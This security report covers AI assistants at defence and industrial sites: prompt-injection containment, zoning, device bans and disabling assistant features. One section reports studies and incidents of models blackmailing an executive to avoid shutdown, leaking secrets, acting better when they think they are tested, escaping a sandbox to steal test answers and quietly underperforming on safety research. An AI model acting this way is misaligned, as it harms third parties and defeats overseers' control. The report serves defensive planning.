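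Real attempts are not independent. If each had a separate 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, but in some of Anthropic's scenarios all 200 failed. The formula therefore overstates the danger when an attacker keeps sending similar messages to the same well-protected target. It can also understate the danger, because a skilled attacker learns from failures and can practise on a private copy of the product before sending anything.

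### Whether design can contain prompt injection

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop it by keeping commands and data apart, which is not possible inside a language model. Reddy and Gujral add that ordinary language has no fixed format that software can check. In the same month, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

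Tests of published defences also support the pessimists. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and attempts to bypass models' safety rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported near-zero attack success rates, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Even if the model sometimes follows hostile text, the site can limit what happens next. Simon Willison, the developer who criticised the first version of Recall, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft.

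*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system built on a similar principle. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against fixed rules before any action. An instruction in an email, such as "send this file to me", cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, moderately fewer than the 84% completed by a system without this protection.

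Containment works only if the designers find every exit, and ReLeak used three that Microsoft had not fully closed. It also does little to prevent false answers. Hostile text in a maintenance document could make an assistant give an engineer the wrong pressure limit without sending any data out. The case for containment is still stronger than the case for relying on the model to resist, because a site can list and test exits but cannot establish that a model will refuse every possible wording of a hostile instruction.

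The inventory provides most of what a site needs to look for Willison's combination. The table applies it to four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | How hostile text gets in | What the assistant can reach | How information gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot with a work account | Email from anyone | The employee's mail, chats and files | Pictures, links or code, as in EchoLeak and ReLeak |
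| Gemini on a personal phone | Message notifications | Connected accounts, and nearby speech during a call | Video calls and actions in other apps |
| Coding agent with an employee's login | Web pages and downloaded software | Source code, passwords and servers | The internet connection it uses for its work |
| Model on an isolated network | Documents that staff import | Files on that network | Only the controlled transfer |

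### When an assistant exceeds its instructions

*Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study (Lynch et al., June 2025), tested whether AI systems might behave like malicious insiders. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company, along with a harmless business goal. In one scenario, emails in the account showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

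In another scenario, more relevant to a defence contractor, a model facing replacement could leak the confidential design of a military technology to a rival company that claimed to share the model's goal. Every model leaked information in at least some of the espionage tests. The harmful behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals.

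Telling Claude Opus 4 not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37% but did not eliminate the behavior. An instruction in an assistant's settings is therefore no substitute for denying it access.

Critics called the experiments contrived, with some justification. The researchers put the damaging secret and the threat in the same small mailbox and left the model few other ways to pursue its goal. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This makes the objection less reassuring, because a model that behaves better in tests could give a site false confidence.

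Anthropic has since reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and later Claude models do not blackmail anyone in this test. The improvement may be real, but a perfect score on a well-known test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project rather than a fictional company. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the model's cyber abilities. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

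The institute then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

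The test conditions were unusual because the institute had left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which an office assistant would normally have. But the lesson about internet access applies more widely, because the model could reach an outsider's project only through the connection the institute had left open.

Even an environment designed to be isolated may fail. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards loosened, when an agent found a way out to the internet. Scientific American reported that the agent then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the hidden answers to the test. It did this by combining several known types of weakness. Nobody had asked it to attack another company, but doing so helped it score well, which makes this a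 clear example of specification gaming. A site planning an isolated network therefore has reason to check the barrier itself, because the software inside may look for gaps in it.

An assistant can also fail its employer by doing less than it could. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some AI safety research without disclosing it. After staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI compared similar coding tasks presented as either safety research or research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

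The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause. A weapons laboratory or chemical plant has reason to ask whether a model might do the same with its work. OpenAI's comparison covered only AI research, but a site could easily run a similar test by giving the assistant matched tasks with different descriptions and comparing the results.

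These findings show that some advanced models exceed or undermine their instructions under certain conditions. None of them involved an ordinary assistant on an employee's laptop, and most depended on unusual access or weakened safeguards. For an assistant that can only read and answer, unintentional leaks and hijacking are more immediate concerns. The risk that the model itself will exceed or undermine its instructions matters more once a site lets the assistant act on its own.

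### The coding agent on a Pentagon network

On October 29, 2026, Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED that a contractor working for Accenture had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the report, the agent then ran on a Defense Department network for two months before anyone identified it. The report relies on anonymous sources, and the department has not confirmed it.

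*Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information. The system runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, which is heavily secured but connects to the internet. The contractor reportedly gave the agent a login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The login gave the agent administrative access and let it avoid the controls that normally apply when a person signs in. The agent saved its code into the system on the contractor's behalf.

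The agent also needed the internet for its work, and while online it appears to have sent the contractor's login details, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site, but reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged it as high risk. A flaw in the site could let hackers feed instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials. Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) notes that WIRED used the word "appears" for the transfer and did not report that anyone had misused the data.

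An Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. Accenture would not say who had investigated and, when pressed, did not dispute that something that could be called an incident had occurred. The Defense Department declined to comment on its networks. Anthropic referred WIRED to its usage policy, which forbids bypassing security controls without authorisation.

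Defense Department contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. WIRED's sources said that Accenture did not at first report this incident to the government, and that its staff did not treat it as serious or urgent. Matt Triner, founder of the IT consulting company Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that this incident clearly had to be reported, but that contractors risk losing work when they disclose incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that Accenture holds nearly $605 million in Defense Department contracts.

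The case is serious even though the network held no classified data. According to *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), an account of the WIRED article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, former US National Security Agency hacker Jake Williams told WIRED that unclassified facts can reveal a secret when combined, such as the location of dangerous material and the weaknesses of the building that holds it. Staff also test some software on NIPRNet before they install it on classified networks. An intruder with the contractor's login could have hidden a back door in that software, and Williams doubted that automated code checks would reliably find one. 凤凰网 notes that WIRED found no evidence that anyone entered classified systems this way.

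Based on the published account, this case was mainly an honest leak. An authorised contractor apparently wanted to finish legitimate work faster and gave an unapproved tool more access than it should have had, much as Samsung's engineers did. But those engineers shared particular documents, while the contractor shared a login, which let the agent keep collecting and sending information for weeks without further decisions by a person.

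New evidence could change this assessment. If someone had used the flaw in the outside website to control the agent, the case would also be a hijacking. If the agent had sent the passwords when its task did not require it, or against the contractor's instructions, it would also have exceeded its authority. To check these possibilities, investigators would need the contractor's instructions to the agent, the agent's record of its actions and the network's traffic logs. Because the contractor used a personal account, the employer may not control the first two.

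## Dividing a site into areas and finding the rules for each

An assistant can threaten secrecy in a design office and physical safety beside a machine, and many sites have both kinds of area. Most schemes for dividing a site grade only one of these dangers. Classification levels are based on the harm that disclosure would cause. The Purdue Model sorts a plant's computers into levels by how close they are to the machinery, from sensors up to business systems. Either danger can exist without the other, as in a control room that holds no secrets, so a site deciding about assistants needs to grade every area for both.

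### How to divide a site

1. List the information that people can see, hear or open in each area, including anything the assistants in the inventory can reach.
2. Grade the area by the most sensitive item, even if it is there only occasionally.
3. Work out the worst result of a wrong command from the area's computers, and whether anyone could reverse it.
4. Find the laws, contracts and guidance that apply to that information and equipment.
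5. Draw a boundary wherever either grade changes, and check that user accounts and networks follow the same line.

Jake Williams has warned that unclassified facts can add up to a secret. This applies especially to search assistants, which can bring together facts from folders that nobody would read side by side. A site should grade a shared drive by what someone could compile from it, because the combination may be more sensitive than any single file.

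Separating accounts matters as much as separating rooms. If a laboratory engineer opens work mail on a laptop in the canteen, the assistant on that laptop can reach the laboratory's information. But each extra area adds accounts, exceptions and chances for error, so it makes sense to merge areas that have the same grades and rules.

The table divides an illustrative firm into four areas. The firm has 1,000 staff and designs and builds radio equipment for the US military.

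| Area | Staff | Most sensitive information | Worst wrong action | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified room | 60 | Secret requirements and test results | Altering a design file that others rely on | Industrial security regulation |
| Laboratory | 200 | Export-controlled designs and source code | Destroying a prototype | Contract rules for controlled information; export rules |
| Production floor | 340 | Controlled drawings and test procedures | Disabling a machine guard or passing faulty radios | As for the laboratory, plus workplace-safety law and voluntary guidance on plant control |
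| Ordinary offices | 400 | Bids, prices and personnel records | Sending a large payment to a fraudster | Trade-secret and data-protection law |

An assistant could damage different things in the laboratory than on the production floor. Sorting areas by secrecy alone would miss this difference and group the two together, because both hold controlled drawings.

### The classified room

US contractors that do classified work must follow the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which the department made a federal regulation in December 2020, before today's assistants existed. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks that contractors protect classified information, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress. In 2023 DCSA reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts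 to obtain classified information and technology from industry.

*§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), prohibits discussing classified information over unsecured telephones or in any way that "permits interception by unauthorized persons". Read strictly, this excludes any device that listens for a wake word. The complaints about accidental Siri recordings make it hard to defend the looser reading, that such a device permits no interception because it discards speech until it detects the phrase. Other rules govern which devices may enter a secure room.

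Contractors must also control classified information "regardless of media", so a Recall snapshot of a classified page, the text extracted from it and a transcript of a classified meeting all need the same protection as the original information. Recall deletes its oldest snapshots automatically, but contractors must have a procedure for two authorised people to destroy top secret material. The regulation does not specify whether automatic deletion counts as destruction, so a firm would need to ask DCSA.

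Perimeter rules are poorly suited to assistants. Contractors must deter and detect the unauthorised removal of classified material, and they may inspect people at entrances and exits, but searching bags does not detect material that an assistant uploads. The regulation encourages technical means of detection, so firms have good reason to include network monitoring. Contractors must limit inspections to buildings or areas where classified work takes place, so the way a site is divided also determines where guards may search.

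ISOO (2026), the US office that oversees the handling of classified and controlled information, issued a more recent rule that deals with AI directly. Its March 30 notice prohibits agency staff from entering such information into AI systems that are internet-enabled, connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connected to environments without the right accreditation. The notice addresses government agencies and not their contractors, but a contractor would be unwise to allow uses of AI that its government customer prohibits.

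The notice prohibits staff from "input" of protected information, but an assistant that reads the screen can collect it without anyone entering anything. The rule serves its purpose only if opening a document within the assistant's reach counts as input. The words about outside infrastructure are also ambiguous, and a strict reading could exclude even commercial clouds that the government has approved. The sentence is badly drafted because, taken literally, it extends the ban to environments that do meet the standards for controlled information.

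ISOO also distinguishes "open" from "closed" AI systems, and describes closed ones as giving the same output for the same input. Most language models do not do this, even if they never learn from users. The firm therefore learns little from a supplier's assurance that an assistant is closed, and should ask what the assistant connects to.

No consumer or ordinary office assistant may therefore have access to the work of the 60 people in the classified room. This does not rule out all cloud services. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported on a DCSA letter about contractors' use of commercial cloud services on classified contracts, and the Pentagon grades such services by impact level. The rules may also change, since the programme's advisory committee heard in March about a planned modernisation called "NISP 2.0" (NISPPAC, 2026).

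Sweden's Protective Security Act covers activities important to national security as well as classified information, so one law deals with both sabotage and espionage. It applies to private firms as well as public bodies. The Ministry of Finance's *A cloud policy for Sweden* (2026) tells public bodies to check case by case that a cloud service meets the Act's requirements. Information that needs a high level of protection should stay in systems that the public body has a high degree of control over.

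The ministry warns that some countries can require their companies to hand over data even when it is stored abroad. A Swedish body using an American assistant therefore has to consider US law even if the servers are in Stockholm. The same problem may arise with a European supplier and its own government. The policy bans no supplier and treats control as a matter of degree, so two public bodies could reach opposite decisions about the same assistant. A US contractor starts with a simpler question: whether the government has authorised the system.

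### Controlled information in the laboratory

Controlled unclassified information includes material that a company creates or holds on the government's behalf, according to *About CMMC* from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name). A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires defence contractors that hold this information to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

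On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department suspended the second phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in which outside assessors would have begun checking contractors on November 10. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and assess themselves. *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the Justice Department can still bring False Claims Act cases against contractors that do not comply.

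*AI Governance for CMMC Level 2* (Bonnie, 2026) reports that no defence contract clause, CMMC practice or NIST requirement mentions generative AI by name. Some older requirements fit assistants well. Requirement 3.1.20 requires organisations to verify and limit connections to external systems, which would include a supplier's AI servers. Requirement 3.13.12 prohibits remote activation of microphones and cameras, and requires a signal to people nearby when these are on. An outsider who makes a phone's assistant start a video call would defeat that safeguard.

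The contract clause, as reproduced in Parsons' *US Department of Defense Regulations*, also covers cloud services. If a contractor "intends to use an external cloud service provider to store, process, or transmit" covered defence information, the provider must meet the Moderate standard of FedRAMP (the US government's approval programme for cloud services) or an equivalent.

Coalfire Federal's *AI and CUI* treats an assistant as subject to the rules as soon as it can reach a mailbox or document library holding controlled information. A looser reading would exclude an assistant that came with a firm's laptops if the firm never intended to use it for such information. Coalfire Federal sells assessments and benefits from a broad scope, but its reading is safer because an assistant with access to a file may process it without anybody deciding that it should, as EchoLeak showed.

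The choice changes how many people the rules affect. If the illustrative firm has one mail and file system for everyone, the strict reading covers the assistants on all 1,000 accounts, including the ordinary accounts of the 60 people in the classified room. If the laboratory and production floor have a separate system that nobody else can open, it covers those on 540. The firm therefore sets up the separate system, and office staff who need a controlled drawing must view it there.

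This arrangement depends on knowing which documents are controlled. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported complaints that inconsistent marking was causing friction. A Pentagon task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, including clearer marking, a newer version of the NIST standard and a possible narrower restart of the suspended phase, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* stresses that these are options, not approved changes. Until marking improves, the firm should ask its contracting officer about unclear documents and protect them until it gets an answer.

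The government is also preparing rules specifically for AI. The National Law Review describes a clause proposed by the General Services Administration, a government purchasing agency, for large language models that process government data. Public comment on the clause closed on August 3, 2026. In Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI. OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade* notes that the framework must address insider threats, meaning employees and contractors who misuse AI systems.

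### Whether using an assistant counts as an export

Two main sets of US rules apply to the laboratory's designs. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technical data about military items, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly cover technology with both civil and military uses. Under both, sending controlled technical data out of the country is normally an export. Sharing it inside the country with a foreign national who lacks permanent residence or similar status can also require a licence. The firm therefore has to find out where the assistant's servers are and who can read the data on them.

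Processing a controlled drawing on a foreign server looks like a straightforward export. The main counterargument relies on an exception for encrypted data. PreVeil sells encrypted communications, and its *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* points out that ITAR already accepts end-to-end encryption. The exception applies when the sender encrypts unclassified data and only the intended recipient can decrypt it, so a foreign company can store the file but not read it.

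An AI model usually needs the readable text to answer a question about it. On a loose reading of ITAR, a sealed server that deletes the data afterwards could count as the intended recipient, particularly if no employee can see the data. But ITAR also treats using a key to decrypt technical data abroad as a release of that data. The strict reading is much safer, so the firm should treat processing on a foreign server as an export unless an export lawyer or the regulator confirms otherwise.

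Storing data on a server in the United States does not guarantee compliance with export controls, because the supplier's administrators or human reviewers may be foreign nationals. A supplier's statement about compliance does not guarantee it either. Daymark's *Microsoft 365 Copilot in GCC High* presents Microsoft's cloud for defence contractors as aligned with ITAR, the EAR and the defence contract clause, with web access off by default, but Daymark has a commercial interest in the product. Even a compliant cloud does not correct mistakes in the firm's own permissions. If a foreign engineer's account can open a restricted folder by mistake, Copilot may summarise its contents for that engineer.

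### The production floor

The main guidance on AI in plant control is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote. It uses the Purdue Model, which divides a site into levels. Level 0 contains sensors and motors, level 1 the controllers, level 2 the operators' screens for a line or process, and level 3 the systems for the whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Language models typically belong on the business networks, where they can work on data exported from the plant. The AI on the lower levels is mostly narrower software that predicts, for example, when a machine will fail.

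The agencies recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system, so the system has no standing connection into the control network. They also want a person to approve changes to equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. At the illustrative firm, an office assistant may therefore analyse exported records of faulty radios but may not change the temperature of a soldering oven.

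The guidance applies less clearly to an assistant that nobody chose to install. Operators' screens often run on Windows PCs, and a software update could bring Copilot to level 2. The agencies define an AI-enabled system as one with at least one AI component, which would include a PC with Copilot. But they begin with a business case, which could mean they wrote only for companies that deliberately add AI to a plant. Applying the guidance to Copilot makes more sense, because an assistant that can press buttons is equally dangerous whether or not anyone chose it.

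"Safety decisions" is also open to interpretation. If an operator asks an assistant for the maximum oven temperature and then sets the oven by hand, then on a loose reading the operator made the decision. However, a model can generate a false but plausible number that the operator may have no reason to doubt, so the firm should require staff to check any such number against the approved procedure before using it.

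CISA and its partners say the guidance is voluntary, but the production floor must comply with workplace-safety law and the contract clause on controlled drawings. US plants with large quantities of particularly dangerous chemicals must have written procedures for managing changes to equipment and processes, and an agent that adjusts a setting by itself could bypass them. The illustrative firm's chemical baths are too small for that rule to apply, so the firm adopts a similar procedure voluntarily.

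The agencies also say that network diagrams, asset inventories and control logic have lasting value to attackers, so the firm applies the production floor's rules to these files wherever they are, including on an engineer's office laptop. They warn that some plant equipment now has built-in AI that may need an internet connection. Buyers should ask whether the equipment works offline and insist on being able to turn the AI off.

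### Ordinary offices

The firm can use an assistant without breaking trade-secret law, but it can lose the law's protection if it uses one carelessly. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and EU law has a similar test. One employee's mistake does not necessarily end that protection, but a firm would have a much weaker case if it knew its staff were putting bid prices into personal AI accounts and did nothing, especially if the supplier's terms allowed human reviewers to read the prices.

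The law does not list reasonable measures for assistants. Under a loose reading, a confidentiality agreement with the supplier may be enough. A stricter court might also ask whether the firm restricted access to the relevant folders and turned off features it did not need. The inventory, the site's written rules and the dates of any changes to settings would then be useful evidence.

Data-protection law applies because mailboxes and personnel files contain information about people. If the firm had a sales office in Germany, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would require a contract with any supplier that handled personal data for it, and a legal basis for sending the data outside the EU. Sweden's Ministry of Finance notes that a 2023 decision permits transfers to US organisations on an approved list. The firm would still have no contract with the supplier if an employee used a personal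 account for work. Indexing a mailbox also counts as processing personal data, even if nobody asks the assistant a question. In the United States, the rules depend more on the state, and some states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation.

Some office staff handle contract details that the government has not made public but that do not qualify as controlled information. According to the Department of War, the firm must protect these details under 15 basic security requirements. In May 2026, the five governments' cyber agencies issued separate guidance on AI agents that send payments or edit records.

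Offices can contain operational technology too. CISA and its partners define it to include building management, fire control and physical access systems. If the manager of the firm's electronic locks works in an ordinary office, an agent on that manager's laptop might be able to unlock the classified room. That laptop needs the stricter controls of the production floor, even if it holds little sensitive information.

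## Keeping devices out and switching assistant features off

The illustrative firm cannot let a consumer or ordinary office assistant near the work in its classified room. It can keep the device out, or let it in with the assistant switched off. A phone in a locker outside cannot record a conversation in the room, whatever software it runs, but switching the assistant off works only if the supplier's software actually disables it.

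### Phones, watches and earbuds in classified rooms

The Pentagon's phone policy is a useful model because it varies by room within one building. In January 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis ordered a review of personal devices. His main concern was that a device might record sensitive information in a secure room and then be carried out, Stars and Stripes reported. Officials considered banning personal devices from the whole building but acknowledged this would be hard to organise and enforce. The memo Mattis's deputy signed in May was milder and largely clarified existing procedures, according to PBS.

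The policy covers laptops, tablets, phones, smartwatches and other devices. Staff must turn them off and leave them in secure containers outside any room where people keep or discuss classified information. They may still use them in cafeterias and in offices without classified information, as The Washington Times (2018) reported. Turning a phone off matters even when it is outside the room, because earbuds and watches have their own microphones and can stay connected to a phone several metres away. Earbuds in a secure room could pass speech to an assistant on a phone left on in its container.

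Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new cellphone restrictions* (2018) reports that some senior officials can get approval to bring in a government phone if its camera, microphone and wireless functions can be disabled. The policy allows no exceptions for personal phones. It does not apply to devices that can store and transmit very little, such as key fobs for cars or medical alerts.

Rules for mobile devices vary by type of secure room. *Use of Mobile Devices within Secure Spaces* (2017), a directive from the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), covers employees, contractors and visitors, whoever owns the device. But it excludes sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms for the most closely held intelligence, which follow rules from the Director of National Intelligence. A firm therefore has to know how the government accredited its room before it copies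 a rule from another site.

Computers allowed in a secure room can have microphones too. The Department of Defense's *Collaboration Peripherals in Secure Spaces* (2021) covers microphones and webcams in rooms for classified work, including contractor-owned rooms. The simplest precaution is to buy computers without microphones for these rooms, so that nobody has to rely on a software setting to keep a wake-word program from listening.

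Hearing aids are a harder case than phones because the wearer may be unable to work without them. Many connect to phones over Bluetooth, and some can receive sound from a separate microphone elsewhere in the room. US federal agencies must make reasonable accommodation for employees with disabilities, and the Americans with Disabilities Act puts a similar duty on private employers with 15 or more employees. A site therefore needs a way to approve individual models. The security officer can ask the manufacturer whether an audiologist can switch off the wireless link, record the approved model and serial number, and offer to pay for a different model if the link has to stay on. Insulin pumps and glucose monitors that send data to a phone need the same review. It helps to settle these questions before the employee's first day in the room.

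### How sites find forbidden devices

The Pentagon policy relies on random inspections inside classified areas, and uniformed personnel who break the rules can face criminal punishment under military law. Inspections are more likely to catch people who bring in devices regularly than people who do it once. If guards inspect a room on one working day in 20, an employee who carries a phone in every day for three months (about 60 working days) has a 95% chance of having it there during an inspection (1 − 0.95^60). An employee who brings a phone in once, to record one meeting, has a 5% chance.

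Electronic detection can fill part of that gap. In June 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered that SCIFs and special access program facilities, which house other tightly restricted projects, plan for systems that detect electronic devices. The deadline was September 30, 2024, according to Military Embedded Systems' *New security standards for electronic device detection* (2024). The order followed the arrest of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who had posted classified documents online.

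Many detectors pick up the radio signals that phones, watches and earbuds emit. They can run all day and may locate the device, but a phone in flight mode emits almost nothing. This matters more now that some phones can record and transcribe a meeting without a connection and upload the text later. Screening at the door for metal or magnetic parts can find a phone that isn't transmitting, but it causes queues, and keys and belts set off false alarms. For a room with 60 staff, the firm could reasonably combine lockers, a radio detector and occasional searches at the door. The expense isn't justified for its office building, where 400 staff discuss few secrets aloud.

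### Smart glasses

Smart glasses are harder to police than phones because people wear them all day and can record without holding anything up. On January 9, 2026, the US Air Force updated its uniform regulation to prohibit "smart glasses with photo, video or artificial intelligence capabilities" while in uniform. This wording, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Air Force bans smart glasses for troops in uniform*, would also cover glasses that have an assistant but no camera.

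A rule that applies only to people in uniform misses civilian staff and off-duty personnel on the same base. The 104th Fighter Wing in Massachusetts extended the ban to civilians and to military members out of uniform. Its chief of information protection, Dana Thayer, told DefenseScoop that one reason was the unit's move to the F-35, a stealth fighter with sensitive components (*Air Force bans Meta AI glasses over OPSEC concerns*).

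Thayer also described such glasses as constantly recording and sending the data to outside servers, which seems overstated. Meta, which makes the best-known pair, says its glasses activate when they detect a wake phrase such as "Hey Meta". Accidental activation is possible, though, and Task & Purpose notes that Meta stores voice recordings until the customer deletes them. The wearer can also choose to record. Thayer argues more persuasively that the danger extends beyond classified work, for example to guards checking identity cards and medical staff handling health records.

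The other US services have no outright ban. The Navy restricts the use of Bluetooth and hands-free devices in uniform, and the Marine Corps lets commanders regulate any device that stores, records or transmits data. The Army is testing Meta's glasses and wants to record 1,000 hours of vehicle maintenance to train an AI system that could guide soldiers through repairs. A ban and a trial both make sense, because a base with stealth aircraft has different secrets to protect than a workshop repairing ordinary trucks. A company with several sites should also be willing to ban a device at one and buy it for another.

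### Camera and phone rules in factories

Chip and electronics manufacturers restricted cameras long before phones had AI assistants. Samsung limited camera phones at its plants in 2003, and large South Korean manufacturers commonly require staff and visitors to cover the lens with a sticker or install an app that disables the camera on site. These rules protect things a photograph can capture, such as the layout of a production line or the settings on a machine's display.

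A sticker over the camera leaves the microphone and the assistant working, so a technician could still dictate those settings to a chatbot. A factory that keeps its old camera rule therefore has to extend it to cover recording and AI features. Some industrial sites already have broader rules. The Anniston Army Depot in Alabama prohibits taking photos and videos, storing media and recording audio, according to Task & Purpose. Control apps can block more than the camera, but visitors may reasonably refuse to let another company control their phones. A site can avoid that dispute by having visitors leave their phones in lockers.

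A complete ban on phones is harder on a production floor than in a meeting room, because maintenance staff use them to call for help, look up manuals and photograph faults. The example firm could keep personal phones and smart glasses in lockers at the entrance to the line and give technicians shared company phones with no personal accounts and no assistant. Visiting service engineers would need the same rule, since their employers' laptops may have assistants that the firm has never inspected.

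### Settings that remove or restrict assistants

If a device has to stay, an administrator can restrict its assistant through device management, which lets an employer enforce settings that the user cannot change. There is rarely a single setting that turns off all AI features.

| Feature | Main control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on Windows | Disabling the policy "Allow Recall to be enabled" removes the feature and deletes saved snapshots; the PC must restart | PCs the employer does not manage |
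| Copilot app on Windows | A policy that uninstalls the app, or a rule that stops it from running | Copilot on the web and inside office programs |
| Siri and Apple Intelligence | Separate restrictions on Siri, writing tools, summaries and outside AI services | Several work only on "supervised" devices, which an organisation sets up under its full control |
| Gemini on Android | Turning Gemini off for work accounts; stopping assistants from receiving the screen content of work apps | Personal accounts and the personal side of a shared phone |

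Windows also has a policy that leaves Recall installed but stops it from saving snapshots. Removal is the better choice at a sensitive site because nobody can then turn the feature on by changing a setting. Copilot is harder to remove. When Microsoft introduced its policy for uninstalling the app in early 2026, the policy worked only if the user had neither installed the app personally nor opened it in the previous 28 days. It also removed the app only once, so the user could reinstall it. A rule that blocks the app from running is stronger, but it identifies the app by publisher and package name, so it may not match a renamed or merged app.

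An employer's record that it has sent a setting to a laptop does not prove that the laptop applied it. The firm can check in four steps:

1. Read the setting on the device itself. On a PC without Recall, the list of Windows optional features should show it as disabled, with its files removed.
2. Sign in as an ordinary employee and try every way of starting the assistant, including the wake phrase, the keyboard key, the right-click menu, the browser and the office programs.
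3. Look for data from before the change, such as old snapshots, transcripts and conversations in the supplier's cloud.
4. Repeat the checks on a few devices before releasing each system update to the rest.

A random sample is enough to find a common fault in a large group of computers. If 60 randomly chosen laptops out of 1,000 all pass, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 1,000 would fail. Dozens could still be faulty, so the firm should check every computer used for classified or export-controlled work.

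Updates can bring back an assistant that was switched off, even if the setting itself still works. The Windows policy "Turn off Windows Copilot" controlled an early version that opened in a side panel. Microsoft then replaced that version with a separate app, told administrators that the old policy did not cover it, and recommended blocking the app another way. An administrator who relied on the old policy alone would have had Copilot back. On iPhones, Apple began turning Apple Intelligence on by default with an update in early 2025, and some users reported that the next update turned it on again after they had switched it off. Restrictions that an employer enforces should survive updates better than settings that users choose themselves. Those restrictions still need testing with the new Siri AI, because it can do more than the older Siri.

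### What public institutions switched off

On February 16, 2026, the European Parliament's technical support desk told members that it had disabled "built-in artificial intelligence features" on work tablets, according to a Politico report excerpted in beSpacific's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) adds that the decision also covered smartphones. The disabled features included writing assistants, virtual assistants, and text and web page summaries. Email, calendars and other everyday apps stayed on. The Parliament did not name the manufacturers or operating systems.

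The support desk said that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have handled itself. The IT department could not guarantee the security of that data and was still assessing how much of it the suppliers received, so the department considered it safer to keep the features off "until this is fully clarified". That uncertainty is a good reason for a temporary ban, even without evidence of a leak, but a weaker reason for a permanent one, because testing can establish where the data goes.

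The Parliament also advised members to review the AI settings on their own phones and not to let AI tools scan work emails or documents, but it could not enforce this advice. A member who forwards a draft law to a personal phone moves it from a device without the features to one that may have all of them.

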